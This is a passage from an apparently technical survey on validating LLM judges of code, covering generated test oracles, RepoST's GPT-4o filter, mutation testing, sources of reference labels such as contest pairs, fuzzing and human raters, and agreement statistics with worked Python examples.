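| fails | fails | rejects both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the edit inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserts that this error occurs. Such assertions appear in 37–57% of the tests that record a fault, depending on the project, but in only 3–9% of those that reveal one.

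Test generators usually discard tests that fail on the current code. When that code is faulty, as it is here, this filter would remove every test that reveals the fault. Of the remaining tests, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. These shares would be far lower across a mostly correct project, because they come from code with a known fault that existing tests miss. But when Charoosaei and colleagues carried these incorrect tests forward through later changes to each project, 83–91% still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code at the end.

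In another study, the models rarely wrote assertions that matched the buggy behaviour. For *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took 36 real Java bugs, each with a test that exposes it, and deleted the assertions. They then asked two older models, GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, to write new assertions from the buggy code. When the prompt included the whole class, 76% of the completed tests compiled and 71% failed on the buggy code, as they should. Only 54% also passed on the fixed code. When an assertion was wrong, then, it usually failed on the fixed code too. The set-up probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The inputs were already known to trigger the bug, and the models did not have to keep revising their assertions to make the buggy code pass.

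A test that expects a function's buggy output is correct if it checks that a rewrite preserves behaviour, since fixing the bug would change the behaviour, but wrong if it checks that the code does what its users want. RepoST's tests use the GitHub function as the standard, including its bugs, so a model that writes a corrected function can fail them. The judge's instructions need to state which purpose the tests serve.

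### What running the tests settles

Each of these faults shows up when the tests run on a suitable second program.

| Fault | Kind | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected value | unsound | a trusted reference implementation fails |
| Assertion that cannot fail | weak | a deliberately broken version passes |
| Check on printed text | unsound | a correct version with other messages fails |
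| Mock that hides a difference | weak | a version broken in the hidden part passes |
| Recorded bug | unsound | the corrected code fails |

The easiest run uses the reference implementation itself, as RepoST does with a duplicate of the copied function. RepoST's tests have no expected values, so this run cannot find wrong ones, but it does find crashes, random results and tests that interfere with themselves. The following test interferes with itself.

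```python
def take_best(scores):
    scores.sort()
    return scores.pop()

data = [7, 3, 9]
assert take_best(data) == take_best_copy(data)
```

The first call returns 9 and removes it from the list, so the second call returns 7. The assertion fails even though the two functions are identical. Giving each function its own copy of the list fixes the test.

If there is no reference implementation, a model can write one from the description. Nexus runs the proposed tests against such an implementation and sends those that fail back for correction. With GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted 58% of expected outputs correctly on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, compared with 46% for the best earlier method. Some of that gain may come from another part of the system, in which four agents with different prompts discuss each expected value. When the same model writes the test and the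 implementation, both can be based on the same misreading of the description, in which case the wrong test passes.

Branch coverage is the share of a function's branches that the tests execute. It helps find code that no test reaches, but it does not measure whether the tests check the function's results.

```python
def label(score):
    if score >= 50:
        return "pass"
    return "fail"

def test_label(f):
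    f(70)
    f(30)
```

The two calls take both branches, so `test_label` reaches 100% coverage. It has no assertion, so it would pass whatever `label` returned. Adding `assert f(70) == "pass"` and `assert f(30) == "fail"` leaves the coverage at 100% and makes the test much stronger. It would still not detect `>` written instead of `>=`, because that requires a call with exactly 50.

A coverage tool counts the code that ran before an assertion failed, so a high coverage figure can come partly from tests with wrong expected values. In the Java study, Shi and colleagues found 623 test files that failed because an assertion contradicted the reference implementation.

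RepoST guards against missing assertions with simple checks on the text of the script. The test function must call both the copied function and the new one, it must contain at least three assertions, and the main program must not call it inside a block that catches errors. These checks take almost no compute and would reject `test_label` as it stands, but three lines of `assert True` would satisfy the assertion count.

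Deliberately broken versions of the code, called mutants, measure the tests' strength more directly. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as `>=` to `>`, and reruns the tests. A test that fails has caught the mutant, and if none fails, the tests are too weak to detect that change. `test_two` from the first section catches a mutant of `top` that sorts in the wrong direction, but misses `top_b`.

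A crash can make weak assertions look strong, because a mutant that throws an unexpected error fails even a test that checks nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore designed mutants to test the assertions themselves, by flipping a returned true or false, adding one to a returned integer or extending a returned string. They counted a mutant as caught only when an assertion failed. The assertions were strong on average by this measure, but weaker when the function returned an object with several fields.

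The tests' inputs were a bigger problem. The tests tried null in only 35% of cases where a parameter could be null. They tried negative numbers in 24% of the cases that allowed them, and empty strings and collections in 39%, compared with over 93% for true and false. The tests were worst at checking error handling, with an average score of 0.10 out of 1 for detecting that an error handler's contents had been removed. Such tests are likely to miss mistakes like the one in `top_b`, which appears only at `n = 0`.

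A mutant can survive a good test if it behaves the same as the original. For example, changing `[:n]` to `[0:n]` in `top` doesn't change its behaviour, so no test can catch it. Charoosaei and colleagues gave a model up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished each surviving mutant from the original. The model succeeded for 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. The rest were either equivalent to the original or too hard for the model to distinguish from it. Measuring the strength of tests therefore raises the equivalence problem again, although a mutant that some test has caught is safe to use.

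Researchers seldom use this check on model-written oracles. In the review by Mughal and Bilal, 52 of 83 studies compared the oracles with known good ones, and only 13 used mutants to see whether the oracles caught faults. A test can closely resemble a good one and still be weak. Of the 83 studies, 38 reported weak or missing assertions and 11 reported over-strict ones, though researchers may just be more likely to notice or report weak tests.

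### RepoST's five conditions

After these runs, RepoST asks GPT-4o whether the tests are correct. The prompt contains the whole script, including the copied function, its mocks and the tests. GPT-4o gives its reasoning and then answers "yes" only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The function returns something, or changes a global variable or one of its arguments.
2. The tests check only returned values and the state of variables, and ignore printed or logged text.
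3. A new implementation passes every test if, and only if, it does exactly what the original does.
4. The assertions are reasonable. The prompt's example of an unreasonable one compares the return values of functions that return nothing.
5. The tests are not trivial.

The first two are clear, and a program could check much of both. The example in the fourth is useful because it describes the fault in `test_in_place`. Apart from that example, "reasonable" and "trivial" are not defined.

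The third condition contains two requirements. The "if" part requires every equivalent implementation to pass, which makes the tests sound. The "only if" part requires every other implementation to fail, which makes the tests perfectly strong. No finite set of tests can meet the second requirement for a function with unlimited inputs, because someone can always write a wrong function that is correct on every tested input.

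```python
def top_fake(scores, n):
    if scores == [7, 3, 9]:
        return top(scores, n)
    return []
```

`top_fake` passes `test_two` and `test_zero`. A test with another list would catch it, but adding that list to the `if` line would make `top_fake` pass again. The condition can be met only for functions with very few possible inputs, such as one that takes a single true-or-false value.

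The condition also conflicts with the test-generation prompt, which rules out tests of error handling and printed text. An implementation that handles errors differently or prints different text can therefore pass every permitted test without doing "exactly" what the original does.

A judge that applied the third condition literally would reject almost every set of tests. GPT-4o accepted many, so it must have applied a looser standard, which the prompt does not define. The human raters had the same instructions and also had to choose a standard. They agreed with nine of the ten acceptances they checked but only six of the ten rejections, which is consistent with GPT-4o applying the condition more strictly than they did.

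Using one answer for all five conditions also makes a "no" ambiguous. It may mean that the tests reject good code, that they miss obvious mistakes, or that the function only prints. Only the first two call for new tests. Peng and colleagues found that judges do worse with several requirements in one call, as reported in the previous section, which is another reason to split the question.

A better prompt would replace "exactly the same" with realistic mistakes and require code as evidence. The following version is an untested illustration.

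```text
The original function, its helpers, its mocks and the tests are below.
A new implementation is correct if, for every valid input, it returns the
same value and leaves its arguments in the same state as the original.
Valid inputs: [list them]. Printed text and error messages do not count.
```

To check whether generated tests are too weak, the judge tries to write an implementation with a plausible mistake that passes every test, and to give one valid input, or one reply from a mocked service, for which that implementation's result is wrong. To check whether the tests are too strict, it tries to write a correct implementation that fails a test.

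If you cannot find one, answer "none found".
```

A script can check the whole answer to "too weak". It runs the faulty implementation against the tests, which should all pass, and then runs it and the original on the stated input, where the results should differ. For "too strict", the script can confirm only that the new implementation fails a test. Someone still has to decide whether that implementation is correct, which is the equivalence question. An answer of "none found" does not prove that the tests are good.

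### Twelve inputs and one score

RepoST's question-scoring script, whose mock always finds the word "explicit", shows what this evidence would look like. The version below uses shorter names and omits the details of the service.

```python
TEMPLATE = "Is the following question explicit or implicit? [input]"

def ask_model(prompt):            # the mock
    score = "explicit" if "explicit" in prompt else "implicit"
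    return [{"question": prompt, "score": score}]

def score_question(text):         # the function under test
    return ask_model(TEMPLATE.replace("[input]", text))
```

Because of the template's wording, even the implicit question in the tests ("What is the meaning of life?") gets the score "explicit". The tests look thorough. They also include an explicit question, an empty string, a very long string and one with special characters, and comments label each case.

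This implementation never contacts the model at all, and it passes all twelve tests:

```python
def score_question_new(text):
    return [{"question": TEMPLATE.replace("[input]", text),
             "score": "explicit"}]
```

The earlier checks would not find the problem. The body of the copied function is the same as on GitHub, so the syntax trees match. A duplicate of the function passes. The function has no branches, so one call gives full coverage, and the tests have twelve assertions where three would do. The tests do catch some mistakes, such as forgetting to insert the question, because the mock returns the prompt as part of the result.

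The same feature also makes the tests too strict. In one case, the question has spaces around it. An implementation that trims them before sending the prompt fails, although the real service would very likely give the same score.

A judge can find the fault by reading only if it follows the text from the template into the mock. A judge that relied on the comments would conclude that the tests cover explicit, implicit and neutral questions. It is simpler to print the twelve results and see that the score never changes. An easy fix is to have the mock return prepared replies, at least one of each kind, without searching the prompt. `score_question_new` would then fail as soon as the reply was "implicit".

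### How well models judge tests

Few studies have measured this. In 65 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the model writes an oracle and something else applies it, usually by running it. In 16, the model itself judges the software's behaviour. In only two, the model checks an oracle from another source, which is roughly what GPT-4o does in RepoST. The review covers only peer-reviewed work on oracles, so it will have missed some preprints, but the imbalance is large.

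*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest relevant benchmark. Its unit-test task has 840 pairs of test cases, each case consisting of an input and an expected output. The judge reads a competition problem and a pair, then picks the case whose output is correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the outputs, and the benchmark's known answers determined which were correct. The judge is given no code and cannot run anything. It sees every pair twice, once in each order, so a judge that always picks the second case scores 50%.

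| Judge | Picking the correct test | Picking the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 58.3% |

Qwen3-8B judges programs fairly well but tests barely better than chance, so validating a judge on one task does not validate it on the other. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The pairs are also harder than average, because Jiang and colleagues left out problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect outputs.

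Swapping the two candidates also changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points across the benchmark's three tasks (judging programs, repairs and tests). Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second position on all three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

A filter like RepoST's has to accept or reject a single set of tests, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often judges wrongly accept or wrongly reject one. Choosing between two is probably easier. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score programs one at a time from 1 to 5, the correct and the incorrect program got the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. They did not repeat this for tests. The task also covers only wrong expected values, so it doesn't show whether judges notice weak assertions or misleading mocks.

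Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Gym*, come closer to a filter for generated tests. They collected 565 data-analysis tasks from scientific repositories, which rarely include tests. For each task, GPT-5.2 first judged whether the reference results were complete and meaningful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote an evaluation script that checks whether a solution's output files are close enough to those results. One of the researchers independently labelled 52 of the reference results. GPT-5.2 agreed on 48 and wrongly rejected the other four. None of the 27 results it accepted was a false acceptance, but with so few, the true error rate among acceptances could still be as high as about 13%. These judgments were about output files, so they are only indirect evidence about judging tests.

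For 50 tasks, doctoral students also wrote evaluation scripts by hand, which took 175 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each generated script with the human-written one and rated it from 1 to 5 on three criteria: what it measures, where it sets the thresholds, and which files it reads. One researcher rated 20 of the scripts the same way. The researcher and the model gave identical ratings 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 98% of the time. The 98% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the average ratings were close to 4 and a rater who always answered 4 would be within one point of every rating from 3 to 5. The judge was also the model that had written the scripts, and it had a human-written script to compare them with, which a judge used to filter tests normally lacks.

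Moussa and colleagues then ran the human-written and generated scripts on 424 solutions written by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using the human-written scripts as the standard. The generated scripts passed 66.1% of the good solutions and failed 91.0% of the bad ones, and were right 87.5% of the time overall. Scripts from a simpler prompt failed every solution but were still right 86.1% of the time, because only about 14% of the solutions were good.

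Only 54% of the solutions that the generated scripts accepted were good. Of the 424 solutions, 59 were good and 365 were bad, and the scripts passed 39 of the good ones and 33 of the bad ones. With the same error rates and a pool that was half good, 88% of the accepted solutions would be good. Some of the 33 bad solutions may be borderline, since Moussa and colleagues report that the disagreements concentrate near the thresholds. Their training runs on accepted solutions still improved the models.

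On the judge's scale, a 4 means that the remaining differences are unlikely to change whether a solution passes or fails. The scripts averaged about 4, and a human reader mostly agreed with the ratings. But nearly half of the solutions that the scripts passed failed the human-written check, which became clear only when the scripts were run on actual solutions.

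## Collecting reference labels

If one in ten reference labels is wrong, a judge that makes no mistakes scores only about 90%, and a judge that repeats the labels' mistakes can score higher. The labels therefore need to be checked before they are used to evaluate the judge. Reference labels come from four main sources.

| Source of the label | "Different" is wrong when | "Equivalent" is wrong when |
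|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | a test is unsound, or the program was merely slow | the tests miss the difference |
| Differential fuzzing | the input was not valid | no generated input hits the difference |
| Pairs built to match or differ | the edit changed nothing that matters | the pair shares only part of its job |
| Expert raters | the rater used a stricter definition | the rater overlooked the difference |

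The errors in the last column are harder to notice, because an "equivalent" label comes with no input that anyone can rerun.

### Existing tests

The easiest method is to run existing tests and label code correct if it passes. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, planned to score eight models this way on CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and tests. They first ran each reference solution on its own tests, and the solutions to 20 Java and 39 Python problems failed.

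Crupi and colleagues next tried functions that do nothing. An empty body passed all the tests for 9 Java problems. A body with only a dummy return statement, such as `return null` or `return 0`, passed for 17 more Java problems and one Python problem. In total, do-nothing functions passed for 26 of the 230 Java problems, or 11%. If a judge had correctly rejected one of these functions, that would have been counted as a false rejection. They dropped all the faulty problems and kept 184 in Java and 190 in Python.

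These checks are easy to repeat on any runnable benchmark, but they find only the worst tests. Tests that reject `return 0` may still accept a function that is wrong on half its inputs.

Many equivalence labels come from programming contests, whose websites run each submission against hidden tests. Researchers pair two accepted solutions to the same problem and label them equivalent. The next two functions, adapted from such a pair, add up the first `n` digits after the decimal point of `a / b`.

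```python
def digits_exact(a, b, n):
    total = 0
    for _ in range(n):
        a = (a % b) * 10
        total += a // b
    return total

def digits_float(a, b, n):
    decimals = str(a / b).split(".")[1]
    return sum(int(d) for d in decimals[:n])
```

For 10/3 and 16 digits, the first returns 48, the sum of sixteen threes. The second returns 50, because Python rounds 10/3 to 3.3333333333333335. Few people would notice this difference by reading the code.

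Kachroo, Hui and colleagues found this pair while auditing EquiBench, a benchmark of program pairs (*Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, 2026). They examined three sets of 400 Python pairs, with half of each set labelled equivalent and half labelled different. Their system used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose inputs on which two programs might behave differently, and to predict each program's behaviour without seeing the other. When the system disputed an "equivalent" label, the researchers ran both programs on a proposed input.

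The runs refuted 111 labels in the set of independently written programs, 105 in the set where both algorithms and variable names differed, and none in the set where only the variable names differed. Kachroo and colleagues report the first two figures as 28% and 26% of all pairs. But a counterexample can refute only an "equivalent" label, and each set has 200 of those, so more than half of the "equivalent" labels in those two sets were wrong. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the labels that the system accepted, or lower if some of the inputs break a contest's rules. The method does require each input to lie in a range declared beforehand.

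A "different" label from a contest is usually safer, because one of the two programs failed a test that the other passed. However, Sun and colleagues also count a submission as incorrect in their dataset if it ran out of time or memory, so a slow program that would have printed the right answers is labelled "different" from a fast one. They examined 72 apparent errors by judges and found that 17 were faults in the labels.

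Some datasets make their labels nearly impossible to check. *CRUSTPairs* (2026) offers 1,857 pairs of C and Rust programs whose equivalence it describes as "inherited, not verified". It includes no tests, the programs do not compile as they stand, and the original submission numbers are missing, so a user who doubts a label cannot look it up.

Fixes to real projects can also pass every test and still behave differently from the reference fix. Kachroo and colleagues also took 331 model-written bug fixes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues, and confirmed by execution that 94 of them (28%) behave differently from the reference. A fix that behaves differently may still solve the issue. In one case from the web framework Django, the model's fix clears one part of a cache where the reference clears all of it, and whether this matters depends on what the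 issue asked for. "Same as the reference" and "solves the problem" are therefore separate labels, and the judge's prompt should ask for the one used in the labeled data.

### Generated inputs

Differential fuzzing compares programs on thousands of generated inputs instead of a handful of tests. Dristi and Dwyer used it in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to label rewrites by six models. They took 364 Python programs, including all 164 in HumanEval and 100 each from MBPP and APPS. Each model rewrote every program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, which gave 4,368 rewrites.

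To avoid meaningless inputs, the researchers reused rules from earlier work that describe what each program accepts. GPT-4 had inferred these rules, and people had checked them. A fuzzer then generated 2,000 inputs for each function, or 1,000 for each complete program. The researchers labeled a pair "different" if even one input produced a mismatch.

After removing rewrites that timed out or did not compile, Dristi and Dwyer had 3,538 left, of which 933 (26%) were not equivalent to the original. GPT-4o, Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5 had the lowest rates of non-equivalent rewrites, at 19–22%, and Codestral had the highest, at 35%. Of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, 202 (22%) passed the benchmarks' own tests. More tests per problem did not obviously help. The tests missed about 22% of non-equivalent rewrites in both APPS, which has about 21 tests per problem, and MBPP, which has three, although APPS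 programs are also more complex.

Someone using test results as labels needs a different fraction, the share of *passing* rewrites that are faulty. If every rewrite in which fuzzing found no fault also passed the tests, 2,807 passed in total, and the 202 found to be faulty are 7% of them. The real share is probably higher, because fuzzing misses some faults too.

The 26% error rate also depends on which rewrites the researchers removed. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against treating results for the rewrites that remain after filtering as results for every attempt. Counting all 830 removed rewrites as failures would raise the rate to 40%, although some may only have been slow. The prompts also told the models to return the program unchanged if they could not improve it safely. Dristi and Dwyer do not report how often this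 happened, but unchanged copies count as equivalent rewrites. If there were any, the error rate among programs the models actually changed must be higher than 26%.

Agreement on 2,000 inputs is good evidence that simple functions are equivalent, but poor evidence for code with rare special cases. If two functions differ only at one value of a 32-bit argument and the fuzzer draws values at random, a run of 2,000 inputs has about a one in two million chance of exposing the difference. It is more honest to record such a label as "no difference in 2,000 inputs" than as "equivalent", so that a later counterexample can overrule it.

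### Pairs built to match or differ

Another approach is to modify a program in a way that makes the label for the resulting pair known in advance. Renaming variables produces an equivalent program, and the EquiBench audit refuted none of the labels made this way. Changing `>` to `>=` usually produces a program that behaves differently, which can be confirmed with a test on which the two programs give different results. These labels are reliable, but the pairs are much simpler than most real rewrites, so a judge's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on harder cases.

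Automatic pairing fails badly when the label describes something other than the pair. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, found this problem in BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java methods that many researchers have used to test whether a model recognises code with the same function. Its human judges looked at one method at a time and decided whether it performed a given task, such as copying a file. They never compared two methods, and their instructions allowed a method to do unrelated things as well. For 88% of the methods, only one judge provided the label.

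A script then paired the methods that shared a task, which turned about 15,000 positive labels into nearly nine million "true" pairs. A method that only copies a file could be paired with one that installs a program and copies a file in the process.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul had people examine 406 pairs from the part of the dataset where the paired methods look least alike. They estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in that part do not have the same main function (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). Sharing a main function is a looser requirement than functional equivalence, so even fewer pairs would count as equivalent. Of 179 papers that used the dataset, they estimate that 128 contain results that the dataset's labels could affect.

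Wrong examples are often scarcer than right ones, but a model asked to write them may return the original unchanged, make a harmless edit, or produce something so broken that any judge would reject it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how far such a fault can affect later results. In that study, which was about text, a model wrote a false answer to go with each true one, and judges had to choose between them. One judge picked the true answer 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap persisted when the Turkish sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment with a second answer-writing model seemed to explain it.

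Then Ballı read some of the items. A five-token limit meant for the judges' one-word replies had also cut off the false answers. Of these, 81% contained only the start of a polite opening and another 12% repeated the true answer, so the judge had no real false answer to compare with the true one. With the limit corrected, the same judge was right on all 80 items in a new run.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each generating model and prompt before computing any statistics. Reading 13 items gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item if 30% are faulty, but it takes 44 if 10% are.

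For code, a script can do much of this checking. It can check that each supposedly wrong rewrite parses, that its syntax tree differs from the original's, and that some valid input gives a different result. A rewrite for which nobody can find such an input should not be labeled "different". Someone should still read a sample, because a rewrite that crashes on every input would pass all three checks but be useless for testing the judge.

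### What people add, and what they miss

Human raters are needed when the original code will not run, or when the question is whether an input is valid. Their labels are less reliable than the term "ground truth", which is often used for them, implies.

*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings of 786 pairs of similar functions, each rated by three people. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha averaged 0.83 on whether two functions have the same goal, 0.74 on their operations and 0.71 on their effects. People agreed least on effects, which matter more than goals for functional equivalence.

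Agreement between human raters can be much lower. In *VeeReview* (2026), which tested an automatic reviewer of proposed code changes, Cohen's kappa among the human raters was 0.154, below the study's minimum of 0.61. With such labels, a low score for the automatic reviewer shows that it disagrees with these raters, but not that it is wrong. Test code may be especially hard to label consistently. In *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026), raters matched methods between old and new versions of a program. Their kappa was 0.76 to 0.88 on four sets of pairs, but 0.40 on one set of test code, where the tests had similar-looking set-up code and assertions but checked different things.

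Some disagreements arise because the raters lack information. *VulValidate* (2026) compares its labels for security flaws with those of two earlier teams, whose agreement with each other was only 0.55. One of those teams found 104 vulnerable functions in two datasets and concluded that none could be judged from the function body alone. Raters of rewritten code have the same problem when the answer depends on a helper or caller they cannot see.

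Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, compared unit tests, an LLM judge and expert raters on the same code. They removed functions from the repositories of published language-model research and had models rewrite them using the papers. Three models, each prompted directly and also run as an agent, produced 168 solutions to 28 tasks. The LLM judge saw the reference code, and the experts spent about ten minutes on each solution.

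Of the solutions, 61 (36%) passed the tests, the raters called 52 (31%) completely correct, and the judge called 31 (18%) completely correct. These are only acceptance rates, with no independent answer to show which acceptances were right, so they don't support Yan and colleagues' ranking of accuracy, which puts tests first, people second and the judge last. The order also changes for one of the agents, with the raters accepting 11 of its solutions and the tests and the judge accepting 10 each.

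The raters and the judge directly contradicted each other on 9.5% of solutions, and in nearly all of those cases the raters accepted code that the judge rejected. Yan and colleagues think that the judge relied too heavily on the reference solution and that the raters were too bold. Raters often marked unfamiliar but plausible code as "logically correct" even when its output was wrong. The scale made this easy because "logically correct" was a middle category for sound ideas with faulty code. A rater who hadn't found the fault could choose it without being clearly mistaken.

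That is the main reason to let raters run the code. Raters who only read code are more likely to accept it if it looks sensible, while one who tries `digits_float` on a few fractions may catch something a careful reader would miss. If only the rewritten function runs, the rater can still work out by hand what the original should return and compare the results.

Raters should not see the judge's verdict either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label conversation excerpts by theme, and showed some of these people a model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people followed them so often that the model scored significantly better against the resulting labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Both tasks involved interpreting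 text. The effect is probably weaker when raters can run the code and see the answer, though a rater who has already seen "equivalent" has less reason to run it.

### A protocol for raters

The following procedure suits either question and needs no special software.

1. Write the definition of a correct answer before anyone labels anything, including the valid inputs and the differences to ignore. Give the raters and the judge the same text. If a disputed case exposes a gap, fix the text and label the affected items again, with both the raters and the judge.
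2. Give the raters both versions, the helpers and a way to run whatever runs. Hide the judge's verdict and its reasoning, and anything else that hints at the answer. One rater in *VeeReview* gave labels that followed whether the project had accepted each change, despite instructions to the contrary.
3. Have at least two people label every item without talking to each other. A single rater's misunderstanding looks exactly like a judge's error.
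4. Allow "unclear", and require a reason for it. Without this option, raters guess, and the guesses end up in the data as facts.
5. Measure agreement on these first labels. Discussion makes people agree, so measuring afterwards would hide how hard the task was.
6. Settle the disagreements, starting with any input that a rater says separates the two versions. Run it if possible. If the dispute is about the definition, someone who did not build the judge should decide.
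7. Keep the first labels as well as the final ones. *VeeReview* used the raters' original labels as its main reference because its first author had taken part in settling the disputes.

A form for one pair could be as short as this.

```text
Verdict:        equivalent / different / unclear
If different:   one valid input, and both results
If unclear:     what is missing
What I ran:     both versions / rewritten only / nothing
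```

For generated tests, the form needs separate verdicts on whether the tests reject correct code and whether they miss plausible mistakes. Instead of an input, the rater supplies a correct implementation that fails the tests or a faulty one that passes them.

The last line of the form lets the researcher compare labels based on execution with labels based on reading. The researcher should leave the "unclear" items out of the accuracy figure but report their number next to it, because 95% accuracy on the clear items is less impressive if a third of all items were unclear. At ten minutes per pair, two raters who each label 100 pairs will need about 33 hours in total, not counting discussion.

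### Which pairs to label

Pairs with identical syntax trees should be a separate group. They make up 81.7% of RepoST's final dataset, so a judge that was right about all of them and only 70% of the others would be right 94.5% of the time. That total would hide its 30% error rate on the pairs that need a judge. Xie and colleagues drew their 20 equivalence items from the evaluation set, where every pair has identical syntax trees. A few such pairs are worth including to catch a judge that cannot read the code at all, but the rest can be left out because a script has already established that they are equivalent.

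A simple random sample of the remaining pairs is the easiest to interpret. It gives estimates of the base rate, the judge's accuracy and both kinds of error, but it includes few rare cases. If 5% of the rewrites are faulty, 100 random pairs will contain about five faulty rewrites, far too few to measure how often the judge accepts them.

Sampling by verdict means labelling a fixed number of pairs that the judge accepted and a fixed number that it rejected. *ReproRepo* (2026) did this for a judge that decides whether two descriptions of a software problem match. One person labelled 150 pairs, 50 for each of the judge's three answers: exact match, looser match and no match. The person could not see the judge's answer but could see its reasoning, which probably revealed the answer for many pairs. The person confirmed 84 of the judge's 100 matches and found 6 matches among the 50 pairs it had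 rejected.

This design directly measures the judge's precision, the share of accepted pairs that are true matches, at 84%. It also shows that 12% of the rejected pairs were matches. These figures alone do not show what share of all true matches the judge finds. *ReproRepo* notes that the judge found 84 of the 90 matches in the sample, or 93%, but the sample has two accepted pairs for every rejected one. If the full pool had nine rejected pairs for every accepted one, then out of 1,000 pairs the judge would accept 100, including 84 matches, and reject 900, including 108 matches. It would then have found only 84 of 192 matches, or 44%.

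Sampling by difficulty works the same way, with groups based on something known beforehand, such as the length of the code or the number of changed lines. It ensures that there are enough hard cases to study, but the overall result then has to be weighted by each group's share of the full pool. Suppose 70% of the pairs in a pool contain short functions and 30% contain long ones, and the judge errs on 2 of 50 sampled short pairs and 10 of 50 long ones. The error rate in the sample is 12%, but for the pool it is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul weighted their 406 pairs this way. The researcher has to record the size of each group in the full pool when drawing the sample, so that the weights can be calculated.

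## Measuring agreement and reading a small validation study

Comparing a judge's verdicts with reference labels gives four counts, and the usual measures of agreement are all calculated from them. Xie and colleagues published these counts for both of RepoST's checks. Three computer science graduate students judged 20 rewritten functions and 20 sets of tests, following nearly the same instructions as GPT-4o.

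| GPT-4o | Raters | Equivalence | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 13 | 9 |
| yes | no (false acceptance) | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes (false rejection) | 1 | 4 |
| no | no | 6 | 6 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the examples left after filtering are of high quality. The counts are consistent with that conclusion, but they are also consistent with the judges being much less accurate.

### Five measures from four counts

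Call the four counts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from top to bottom, and their total *n*.

| Measure | Formula | Equivalence | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (*a* + *d*) / *n* | 95% | 75% |
| Precision of acceptance | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 100% | 90% |
| False-acceptance rate | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 0% | 14% |
| False-rejection rate | *c* / (*a* + *c*) | 7% | 31% |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | 0.89 | 0.50 |

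Precision and the false-acceptance rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of bad items the judge accepts. Precision is the share of accepted items that are good, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of bad items that the judge accepted. In the test check, GPT-4o accepted ten items and nine were good, so precision is 90%. It accepted one of the seven bad items, so the false-acceptance rate is 14%.

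In the formula for kappa, *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each side accepted items at random at its actual rate. In the equivalence check, GPT-4o accepted 65% of the items and the raters accepted 70%. By chance, both would accept 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5% of the items and both would reject 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5%, so *p*ₑ is 0.56. Raw agreement was 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.89. In the test check, *p*ₑ is 0.50, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50.

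### What 13 out of 13 can show

GPT-4o was right about all 13 rewrites it accepted, but a mediocre judge could do the same by luck. If the true precision were 75%, the chance of 13 correct acceptances in a row would be 0.75¹³, or about 2.4%. An exact 95% interval excludes any precision at which a result this high, or this low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. For 13 out of 13, the interval runs from 75% to 100%. The following function computes the interval for *k* successes in *n* trials.

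```python
from scipy.stats import beta

def exact_interval(k, n):
    low = beta.ppf(0.025, k, n - k + 1) if k > 0 else 0.0
    high = beta.ppf(0.975, k + 1, n - k) if k < n else 1.0
    return low, high
```

The false-acceptance rate is even less certain because only six of the 20 pairs were different. Zero errors out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to 46%. The false-rejection rate, one out of 14, could be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%.

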